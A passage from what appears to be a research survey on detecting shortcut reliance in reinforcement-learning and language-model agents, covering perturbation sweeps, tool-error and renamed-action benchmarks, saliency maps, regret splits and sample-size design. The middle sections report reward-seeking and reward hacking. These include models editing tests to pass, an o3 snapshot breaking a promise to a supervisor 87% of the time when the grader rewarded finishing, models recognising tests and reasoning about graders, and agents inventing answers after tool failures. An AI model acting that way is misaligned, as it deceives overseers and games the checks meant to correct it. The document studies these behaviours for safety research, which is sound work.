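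Success changed little for training error rates up to 5% but dropped clearly at 10%, where training was also slower and less stable. The successful example runs in Wu and colleagues' data use about nine tool calls. With nine calls, 37% of episodes would contain at least one error at the 5% rate, and 61% at the 10% rate. Wu and colleagues think frequent errors kept the agent from finishing tasks, which left it with too little reward to learn from.

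That explanation is plausible, but the experiment tests each agent in only one condition, so it can't show whether any agent relied on its training level. The agent trained at 10% could score low in an error-free test because it learned badly, or because it learned something that works only when tools fail, such as making every call twice, which would waste half its calls in that test.

Testing that same agent with 10% errors would help distinguish the two explanations. If it did better with errors than without, it would resemble the counting robot, which needs some of its commands to go missing. If it did badly in both conditions, poor learning would be the more likely cause. For the agents trained at 5% or less, a good score in a test without errors doesn't show that they can handle errors.

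*Learning to Act under Noise* found the opposite effect, with noisy training improving scores in undisturbed tests. Its schedule may be the reason. At least half of the training episodes stay clean, and the program adds more noise of a given kind only when

success on clean episodes − success on noisy episodes of the same tasks < 5 percentage points.

The agent therefore has a chance to learn the task before the noise becomes severe. The condition amounts to a two-point response curve, measured repeatedly during training. An agent that fails equally often with and without noise also meets the condition, a flaw that a curve with more points would share.

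### An error on every first call

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 22 perturbations of 199 short tool-use tasks. The perturbations fall into four groups. The first rewords requests and tool descriptions. The second adds distracting tools, most with the same name as the right one. The third adds misleading information about tools' cost or speed. In the fourth, the first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout or a refused login, and the model gets a second turn.

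Changes of wording lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Distracting tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, errors by about 30 on average, and misleading information by about 40. Larger models were more accurate on clean tasks, but their accuracy didn't reliably drop less.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on the first three groups of perturbations, leaving out runtime errors. They report that this closed about 27% of the gap on runtime errors, compared with the same kind of training on clean examples. The table shows four versions of the same base model.

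| Training | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after a first-call error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool-use training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Supervised, clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

The 27% is the reduction in the gap from 31.5 points to 23.1, but the model's gap was only 23.7 points before any of this training. Reinforcement learning on clean examples seems to have widened the gap, and the perturbed examples mostly prevented that. Accuracy after an error ended up 4 points above the starting model's, so there may also be some real improvement, though each gap is uncertain by about 7 points.

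Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model trying again more often after an error. The model trained on clean examples failed 808 times after an error, making no second call in 380 cases and a wrong one in 428. With perturbed training, failures without a second call fell to about 240, while failures with a wrong second call rose to about 462.

Persistence alone is not enough either. A model that blindly repeated a correct first call would earn full credit in this test, even after a refused login, when retrying would usually achieve nothing in real life.

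A comparison within the other groups gives clearer evidence of transfer. Accuracy on tasks with misleading information was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training only on changed wording and distracting tools, and 30.3% after training on a set of the same size that also included misleading information. Training on the other perturbations alone thus gave a little over a third of the improvement seen after adding misleading information.

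None of these results is a response curve, because the experimenters either always or never inject an error into the first call. Intermediate rates would add nothing, for the same reason as with the moved coin in CoinRun. Making the first one, two or three calls fail would be more informative, because it would show how many failures it takes before a model stops trying.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken recovery from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 191 partly finished tasks containing a failed tool call and had a model continue each one before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version corrected the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. Both versions started from identical histories, so neither had easier errors to correct. One possible reason for the difference from Zhou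 and colleagues' result is that their agents trained on fixed examples, whereas agents that train over many turns face the consequences of their own failed calls.

### Redirected tools

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised and reinforcement-trained versions of one seven-billion-parameter model on simple questions about places and calculations. In one test, the agent calls a familiar tool and receives a message saying that the tool is obsolete and naming its replacement.

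The supervised agent often continued with its original plan and made up the results it would have received. Its accuracy fell by 45 to 48 points, depending on how long it had trained, compared with 8.5 points for the model before training. The reinforcement-trained agent read the message, switched to the new tool and lost much less accuracy. It also did better when the researchers replaced tool names with random labels, leaving only the descriptions to show what each tool did.

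Lv and colleagues think the supervised agent had learned to ignore feedback because every call in its demonstrations had worked. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they altered 30% of the supervised examples, adding changed tool names, unexpected feedback followed by a correction, and fatal errors followed by a refusal. After 800 training steps, the number of points lost on redirected tools fell from 45.3 to 5.3. Using only the examples with unexpected feedback reduced it to 3.2. Supervised learning could therefore avoid this shortcut with better examples.

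Supervised and reinforcement-trained agents both did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run. They often followed the order from training even though the instructions gave the new one. Both also rarely refused when a necessary tool had failed and no alternative existed. The supervised agent typically ignored the error, while the reinforcement-trained agent typically acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but still invented an answer.

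Every training task had a solution, so giving some answer was always better than giving none. Testing the agent at different error rates would not reveal whether it relies on tasks being solvable if it could always find another way to finish them.

### Renamed actions

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of the available actions in 16 environments, replacing them with either synonyms or meaningless symbols. The tasks, the effects of the actions and the descriptions stayed the same. All the trained agents had learned by supervised imitation of recorded runs, so the paper compares them with untrained models, not with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

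On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one trained agent's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 and 3.1 in the two renamed versions. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 and 50.5, so the new names hadn't made the task harder in general. In one example, an agent kept trying to "click" after an environment message listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions.

Renaming the actions often did less damage. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, scored 86.2 on a set of simulated science tasks after training, and 67.1 and 59.5 on two versions with the actions renamed. Before training, it had scored 60.1, 55.3 and 50.8. Training taught the model something useful about the tasks, but part of the improvement depended on the action names.

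To measure this dependence directly, Gu and colleagues offered each action under its old and a new name at once. If an agent uses the old names n_old times and the new names n_new times in each of K tasks, its interface reliance is

exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1))].

A value of 1 indicates no preference. In ALFWorld, a household environment, two trained agents had values of 15.5 and 9.9, while untrained models had values close to 1.

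But the same two agents had values of 1.00 and 0.93 on WebShop, where renaming had ruined the trained agents' scores. A value near 1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work without the old names. The formula also gives exactly 1 for an agent that never manages to use either name. Anyone using this measure should report the two counts with the ratio.

The evidence about interfaces is less specific for reinforcement-trained agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one environment and tested them in four others with different commands. Training a three-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld raised its score there from 13% to 92%, but raised its scores in the other environments by an average of only 4.9 points. A larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in a grid world called BabyAI. A new environment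 changes the commands, observations and required knowledge at once, so these results don't show that the agents relied on particular names. Applying the renaming test to the same agents would show whether they did.

### Noise inside the model

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted full response curves for reinforcement-trained language models, but perturbed the model instead of its environment. They multiplied signals inside the network by random factors, removed some of its internal channels or stored its weights at lower precision. Companies do the last two to make models cheaper to run.

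The table gives WebShop success rates for three ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it typically changes a signal by up to a fifth.

| Training | No noise | With noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 18.7% | 33% |
| Equal noise in every channel | 50.6% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Less noise in sensitive channels (SPrPO) | 60.0% | 30.1% | 50% |

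The agents in the middle row come closest to having trained at one fixed noise level. Training with noise gave them almost no protection against the same kind of noise in testing. SPrPO, the researchers' own method, did better, but it also adjusts the amount of noise during training.

These curves are useful to anyone who plans to compress an agent, but they are poor evidence about spurious cues. The shop, its products and its messages stay the same at every level, so a cue that predicted reward in training still predicts it. Internal noise may expose a habit by pushing an agent off its usual path, as random moves do in the T-Maze. But it also damages the network's ability to read the page and write a valid command, and the success rate combines both effects.

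At the strongest perturbation levels, the curves are no longer informative. When Wang and colleagues stored each weight in only four bits, every training method scored in single digits on WebShop.

### How far graded sweeps exist

As of December 2026, few studies seem to have trained language-model agents at one fixed level of tool errors or data noise and then tested them at several levels. None of the experiments above quite does this. *AgentCE-Bench* varies the error rate only in testing, and Wu and colleagues vary it only in training. The policy in Wellocate was trained at one fixed level and tested at several, but it isn't a language model.

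Computing time is one likely obstacle. A standard training run for the three-billion-parameter travel planner took 176 hours of GPU time, and a full set of matched agents needs a run for every level and seed. A smaller first step would be to take the agents that Wu and colleagues have already trained and test each of them at every error rate, which would fill in the whole grid without any new training.

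The idea of a training level is also less clear for a language model, which has been trained on many error messages before reinforcement learning begins and may already have learned ways to handle them. The base model of Zhou and colleagues, for example, already recovered from some errors, much as the image-rating model already followed suggested ratings. The experimenter should therefore run the starting model through the same sweep. If its curve has the same shape as the trained agent's, the fixed training level probably didn't cause that shape. The error messages should also be realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

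## Shortcuts that a sweep misses, and other ways to look for them

A held-out sweep doesn't reveal reliance on a cue that predicts reward equally well at every tested level. An agent that relies on such a cue can have the same response curve as one that learned the intended skill.

Suppose the simulator in the walking task always puts a red post two paces beyond the mark. A robot could learn to stop two paces short of the post and never look for the mark. It would succeed every time with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of its commands lost, just like the robot that looks for the mark. A matched agent wouldn't help, because an agent trained at 30% would see the same post in the same place and could learn the same rule.

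Moving the post would expose the shortcut. The robot has to stop within eight paces of the mark, so it would still succeed if the post were moved five paces but fail if it were moved ten. But the experimenter has to think of the post first, and some cues are much harder to move because they are part of the training process.

### Aiming at the grader

The most serious case involves the grader, the program or model that scores an agent's output during training. Designers try to choose a grader that rewards what they want, but a capable language model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even if the designers wanted something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

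Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. A language model that could rig the tests for its own code, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. It does exactly what its designers want, so they can't tell from its score why it refrains.

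Let J(π, c) be the return as measured by the grader at level c. A reward-seeker that always predicts the grader correctly, and has the skill to act on its predictions, achieves

J(π, c) = the highest return that any policy can achieve at level c

for every c. Its gap to the matched agent can therefore never be positive. Training on high-regret levels, which helped against the corner shortcut in the cheese mazes, has nothing to work with either, because this policy has no regret. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about adding more varied training tasks, which gives training no way to penalise a model that anticipates the grader correctly in the new tasks too.

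To detect such a model, an experimenter needs a situation in which the grader appears to reward something other than what the designers want, and a measurement that doesn't come from the grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues create this conflict by changing the model's beliefs. They generate thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, that describe what the grader rewards and what another authority wants. For example, the documents might state that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they give both copies the same tasks, which mention neither preference.

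If R is the share of answers that use style f, the result is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

A positive gap means that the grader's supposed preference outweighs the users'. In effect, this is a two-level test that varies a belief and keeps the task the same.

The second authority is meant to rule out an innocent explanation. A model whose only goal is to help its users might learn that the grader prefers a certain style and infer that users prefer it too. Models did make this kind of inference in preliminary experiments with a single authority. The documents also never show a model acting on the preferences, because the fine-tuned model could then imitate what it had read.

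The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer. As with a planted cue, they knew the right answer in advance. The method identified the grader-pleasing and developer-pleasing versions on all four coding tests, but on three of those tests it wrongly found that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed this.

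They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader trended upward during the run, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later snapshots just absorbed the documents better, which should have widened all the gaps.

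In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
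|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Testing the late snapshot with only the second set of documents would have made the model look fairly honest. The results in the other column suggest that much of this honesty depended on what the model expected the grader to reward.

The increase comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because the models and their training differ. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a null result on a new model may just mean that the documents didn't work well, since they had to revise their own many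 times.

The gap was larger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

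### How varied training can favour a general cue

Training at many perturbation levels is the usual remedy for reliance on a cue that works at only one level. It may strengthen reliance on a cue that works at every level, though, because training reinforces any behaviour that tends to accompany reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as agreement with the user, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the average level of the trait changes by

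ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait become more likely, even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself. For example, if 20% of answers have the trait and a training step makes those answers 5% more likely on average, the covariance is 0.01 and the share rises to 21%.

The main experiment used a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The model earned reward only for correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied from 10% to 90% across training runs. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

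A hint that is right only half the time can have this effect because the example question has four options. Guessing scores 25% and following the hint scores 50%, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gains by following it. The tool-using agent dropped its search shortcut when the tag was right only 70% of the time, so how reliable a cue must be for a model to follow it seems to depend partly on how well the model could do without it.

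The equation tracked these changes closely, but it requires the answers' probabilities both before and after each training step, so it can't forecast which traits will spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge, since the same strategy can work in many environments.

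Spreading training over many environments may make an agent less likely to learn a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 training episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times, and so can a general strategy. If the laboratory divides the episodes evenly among 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced only 100 times, but the general strategy can still be reinforced 10,000 times.

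In the essay's toy model of this competition, the agent approaches each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that environment. It gets better at an approach the more it uses it, and some of that improvement carries over to other environments. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as the local skills, adding environments eventually makes it win, even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes.

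The essay describes several of the model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker at all. In the comments, one reader objected that the model ignores the extra learning needed to reason about reward, which may not be worthwhile if the agent needs the local skill anyway. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments but isn't reward-seeking.

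Training across a range of perturbation levels favours general strategies, and the intended skill is often one of them, as it was for the robot that watched for the mark. Such training can stop an agent from relying on the 100-command rule, but it can't favour doing what the designers want over doing what the grader rewards if the two always coincide. This concern applies mainly to language models, since the small network that controls a walking robot probably can't represent a grader.

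### Models that recognise a test

A reward-seeker may also work out who is grading the test. When one model in the study by Højmark and colleagues had to choose between graders and users, it reasoned that it should choose users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a grader would probably check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where the model wrote nothing about a grader.

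Scores may stay misleadingly steady across perturbation levels that look artificial. If a flight database fails on exactly every third call with the same message, a model may become more careful because it suspects a test. Experimenters can use error patterns from real logs, and can compare scores between episodes in which the model mentions a test and episodes in which it doesn't. This comparison will miss cases in which the model suspects a test without writing about it.

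### What a saliency map shows

Another approach is to look inside the agent. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input image that most influence a network's output. In the simplest version, the value for pixel i is

|∂f / ∂x_i|,

which is how fast the output f changes as the pixel's brightness x_i changes. Other versions blur part of the image and measure the effect, or trace the output back through the network layer by layer.

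In Pong, saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player. Yet PPO agents lost heavily when the opponent's paddle stopped moving. The maps are misleading because they show which pixels influence the agent but not how it uses them. An agent might use the ball only to tell when a return is coming and copy the height of its own paddle from the opponent's, and the map would still highlight all three objects. The simplest kind of map also measures only the effect of tiny changes to ordinary screens, whereas a motionless opponent is a large change.

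Observers tend to fill in the missing part with their own explanation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reports that Atrey and colleagues (2020) found researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of such interpretability claims. The other 93% may still be true, but nobody had changed the highlighted feature to see whether the agent behaved as the explanation predicted.

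### Attention and robustness in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues try to make saliency maps more reliable by turning them into numbers. They take a fixed set of 50 screens, add up the saliency of each object's pixels, and track each object's share during training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the shares must come from the network. The researchers call these shares attention, although the networks have no separate attention mechanism.

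They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a range of possible returns), but only about 20% in agents trained with PPO and A2C. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

change = (reward with new colours − ordinary reward) / ordinary reward.

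This came close to −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near zero for PPO and A2C. Changing the score display or the wall, to which the agents gave little attention, had no measurable effect on any of them.

The comparison between QR-DQN and PPO is the most convincing part, because both scored about 400 in the ordinary game, yet differences in their attention predicted which one would fail. However, the comparison covers only a few algorithms, which differ in many other ways. In the HackAtari tests, another DQN variant, M-DQN, lost little of its score when all the blocks turned red, so DQN variants don't all rely heavily on block colour.

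The researchers attribute part of the difference to the replay buffer, which seems to draw attention towards the bricks. In the grid worlds of Suau and colleagues, a large replay buffer protected agents from forming habits. A replay buffer may therefore weaken one kind of shortcut while encouraging another.

A player has good reason to look at the bricks, so they aren't a spurious cue in the usual sense. The failure may be more like that of the agents that lost track of the recoloured ball. The attention figures and the colour test together show that the bricks mattered to these agents, but neither shows what the agents used them for.

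One check used a custom version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward, so the researchers knew which ball was irrelevant. Agents attended mostly to the ball that earned points, but also somewhat to the irrelevant one. In 100 controlled trials per agent, where the agent could reach only one of the two balls, agents mostly went for the ball they had attended to more and sometimes for the other. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences.

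### Buttons that stay in the same place

A third experiment shows how attention might reveal reliance on a cue that an ordinary noise sweep would miss. A simulated human arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a screen. The agent sees the scene and senses the angles and forces in its joints. Because the buttons never move, the agent can learn the right arm position for each colour and ignore the buttons. This shortcut would work at any level of muscle noise the agent could correct by sensing its joints.

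Beylier and colleagues found that agents trained on this task relied more on the joint signals than on vision. Agents trained with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres paid significantly more attention to the buttons. The researchers concluded that the first group may have overfitted to the joint signals.

That is plausible, but the moving-button agents also scored far worse on their own task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4. The extra attention could be typical of agents still learning to find the buttons. A direct test would freeze the agents trained on fixed buttons and move the buttons by 1, 2, 5 and 10 centimetres. If the agents still pressed the old positions, that would be much stronger evidence than the attention figures.

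### Stages in a maze-solving agent

Internal measurements can also show when a shortcut appears. The habits in the grid worlds formed late, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a shortcut that appears early and then goes away. An agent learns to reach cheese in a maze, where the cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest.

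The agent went through three stages. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Its regret fell in steps, while the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the network's internal complexity, also rose in steps. This coefficient reflects how precisely training must set the network's weights to produce its behaviour.

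A sweep over cheese positions would have found a shortcut in the second stage and none in the third, so its result applies only to the snapshot tested. The complexity estimate can help choose which snapshots to test, because a sudden step in the estimate suggests the agent has changed its method. But the estimate alone doesn't identify the cue. The researchers recognised the corner rule by drawing the agent's preferred direction at each point of the maze.

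Some abilities are hard to see from scores. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studied agents that search for food in a large simulated world. The agents remembered food patches and planned ahead, but the researchers could detect this only with methods borrowed from neuroscience. An agent that remembers food patches might have a similar response curve to one that searches well without remembering them.

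### Failing to recognise and failing to decide

Many agents that work from images have two parts. An encoder reduces the image to a short list of features, and an output layer chooses an action from those features. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's regret between the two:

recognition regret = best possible return − best return possible with this encoder

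decision regret = best return possible with this encoder − actual return.

Their worked example has three states, only one of which gives a reward, and the best possible return is 4.263. If the encoder assigns a random label 10% of the time, the best possible return falls to 3.992, a recognition regret of 0.271. If the output layer also chooses at random 10% of the time, the return falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

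In the example of the fork with the lamp and the arrow, this split reveals a difference that a response curve misses. Two robots follow the lamp, so both score 70% when it is wrong 30% of the time. The best possible score is 85%, from following the arrow. One robot's encoder has discarded the arrow, while the other's still represents it but its output layer doesn't use it.

| What the encoder records | Best score with this encoder | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
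|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 70% | 15 points | 0 |
| Lamp and arrow | 85% | 0 | 15 points |

The two robots have identical response curves, but they need different repairs. Retraining only the output layer at the new level would fix the second robot but would not help the first. This retraining is also a practical way to estimate the split, although the retrained robot may fall short of the best score for the same reasons that matched agents do.

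Hüyük and colleagues link the two kinds of regret to two kinds of overfitting. An encoder that records too little, such as only the landmarks along a training course, usually causes recognition regret. One that records too much, such as the make of every car on the road, usually causes decision regret, because the output layer treats similar situations as unrelated when their irrelevant details differ.

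This is useful for choosing repairs but unreliable for detecting shortcuts. The second robot relies on a spurious cue but has no recognition regret. An agent that can't find a recoloured ball has high recognition regret without relying on a spurious cue. A perfect reward-seeker has neither kind of regret, as long as the grader supplies the reward.

### When the evidence disagrees

A sweep is the best evidence of how well an agent will perform with a certain amount of noise, and a saliency map shouldn't override it. If an agent attends heavily to the bricks but keeps its score under every new colour, it can handle those colours.

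The sweep deserves less weight when the question is whether the agent relies on a particular feature. If the curve is flat but a saliency map highlights the red post, the most likely explanation is that the sweep never made the post unreliable. The experimenter should then move only the post. If the robot's stopping place moves with it, the robot relies on the post, even though the curve was flat. If the robot still stops at the mark, the map reflects some other influence. The map is most useful for suggesting which feature to change.

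Finding information inside a network is weaker evidence of reliance than showing that the information affects the network's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report, from the system card for Claude Fable 5, that Anthropic's researchers did both. Simple classifiers could detect from the model's internal activity whether a training environment was easy or hard to cheat in. The researchers also altered that activity to suppress the model's representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

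The lower reward is consistent with the model having used its knowledge of the grader to earn reward. But almost any large change inside a network can make it perform worse, as the curves for internal noise showed. Changing the activity by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the drop came from the grader representation.

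## Choosing the levels, the sample size and the scores to report

Before planning the rest of a sweep, the experimenter should write down a guess at what the spurious cue is, why its usefulness depends on the level, and what response curve it would produce. For the walking robot, the suspected cue is the number of commands issued so far. At level p, 100 commands move the robot about 100(1 − p) paces, so a robot that always stops after 100 commands should do best near 10%, fail at zero and do badly at 20%. If the experimenter can't explain why the cue's usefulness would depend on the level, as with the red post near the mark, a different kind of test is better.

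Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against running an experiment and then looking for a measure that gives the desired answer. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They counted how many of a robot's seven tasks "collapsed" during further training, meaning success fell below half its starting rate. They had fixed four definitions in advance that differed in the test results they included. In one training run, four, six or seven tasks collapsed, depending on the definition.

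### Training levels

Many researchers train agents without any disturbance, which usually makes every held-out level harder than the training level. Training at 10% allows tests at easier levels, where a drop in score is stronger evidence that the agent relies on a spurious cue. It also lets the agent learn cues that work only when there is noise, such as the count of 100.

Training separate groups of agents at several levels is better still, because the hypothesis then predicts that the curve's peak will move with the training level. A counting robot trained at 20% would learn to stop after about 113 commands. It would do best near 20% and succeed only 16% of the time at 10%, where the first robot hardly ever fails. If both groups did badly at the same test levels, something about those levels would be the more likely cause. A peak that follows the training level doesn't prove that the agents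 use a shortcut, since a legitimate policy can also suit one level. The extra groups also serve as matched agents for one another.

### Where to put the test levels

The test levels should lie on both sides of the training level, and some should be far from it. At 5%, half the training level, the counting robot still succeeds 96% of the time. Its success rate drops to 60% at 2%, 26% at 1% and zero at 0%. Testing in steps of five percentage points would miss this decline between 5% and 0%. Above the training level, the success rate falls more gradually, from 84% at 15% to 36% at 20% and 6% at 25%, so evenly spaced levels work well there.

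Little published advice covers how to space perturbation levels, but Patterson and colleagues discuss the similar problem of choosing test values for an algorithm's settings. They describe powers of two as a common choice, with more values where the curve changes sharply and a wider range if the best result is at one end. Logarithmic spacing like this suits a perturbation such as sensor noise, whose strength may range from 0.001 to 1. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the experimenter has to add the unperturbed case separately.

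At very high levels, every policy may fail. With 80% of commands replaced, the robot's 300 commands move it only about 60 paces, so even a perfect policy can't reach the mark. Differences between agents disappear there, as they did for the language models with four-bit weights. They can also disappear when scores are near the maximum, as at the training level, where the counting and camera policies score 99.5% and 100%. Partly to avoid this, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu chose a group of tasks on which their starting policy succeeded 58% of the time, so its scores could rise or fall. On three other groups, it succeeded 83% to 94% of the time.

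A scripted policy or a matched agent can show where the useful range of perturbation levels ends before anyone tests the agents under study. If researchers instead choose the range by watching those agents fail, as Packer and colleagues did with their physics settings, the size of the drop in the agents' scores depends partly on that choice.

### Units and combined perturbations

The same perturbation strength can disturb one agent more than another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested three simulated robots against attacks on their observations. Following earlier work, they allowed each observed value to shift by up to 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. A strength of 0.075 would therefore be half the usual limit for HalfCheetah and one and a half times the usual limit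 for Walker2d.

Different kinds of perturbation are even harder to compare. Wang and colleagues measured theirs as a standard deviation, a probability, a share of the network removed and a number of bits, where fewer bits mean a stronger disturbance. One solution is to express each level by its effect on a fixed reference policy. For example, an experimenter could match the amount of camera blur that lowers a scripted controller's score by 10 points with the share of lost commands that does the same. Without a common scale like this, each kind of perturbation needs its own plot.

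Changing one perturbation at a time makes it clear which one lowered the score. Two perturbations with nine levels each have 81 combinations, but varying each alone takes only 17 conditions, because both series share the starting point. A few joint tests can then check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones. If lost commands alone lower the score by 5 points, blur alone lowers it by 10 and the two together lower it by 40, the combination adds a loss of 25 points that neither series would have revealed. Kirk and colleagues expect tests to get harder with each additional factor that lies outside its training range, so a large joint effect is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify a shortcut.

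### How many episodes

For a success rate s measured over n independent episodes, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s) / n).

At 50% success, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either way with 100 episodes and about 3 with 1,000. Halving the width takes four times as many episodes. The formula wrongly gives a width of zero when every episode succeeds or every episode fails. The Wilson interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, handles these cases better. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a 2026 paper, applies it to training runs and reports an interval from 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes out of 50.

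Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested one frozen robot policy four times, with 210 episodes each time, and got success rates between 54.8% and 62.9%. The standard deviation was 3.75 points, close to the 3.4 points expected from chance alone. If those four results had come from four perturbation levels, a reader could easily have mistaken them for a weak response to the perturbation.

Using the same random numbers at every level removes some of this variation. At each step, the simulator can draw a number between 0 and 1 and replace the command if the number is below p. Every command replaced at 10% is then also replaced at 20%, provided the 20% episode reaches that step. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment, which makes this pairing possible.

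### How many seeds

More episodes give a better measurement of one trained agent. A claim about what training at 10% usually produces is about all the agents that such training could produce, so the sample size for that claim is the number of seeds. With S seeds and E episodes per agent, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_seed² / S + σ_episode² / (S × E)).

Suppose the agents' true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. Running ten times as many episodes per agent lowers it only to 6.3, but training twice as many agents lowers it to 4.6. With the original ten agents, the 95% interval is about 15 points either way. Treating their 1,000 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 3 points either way, which is far too narrow.

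*How Much, Then Where* (2026) handles this with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result. The hierarchical version draws seeds first, then test items within each seed. In a sweep, each draw should take an agent's whole response curve, so that its scores at different levels stay together. Three seeds allow only ten different combinations of seeds, which makes the interval very rough.

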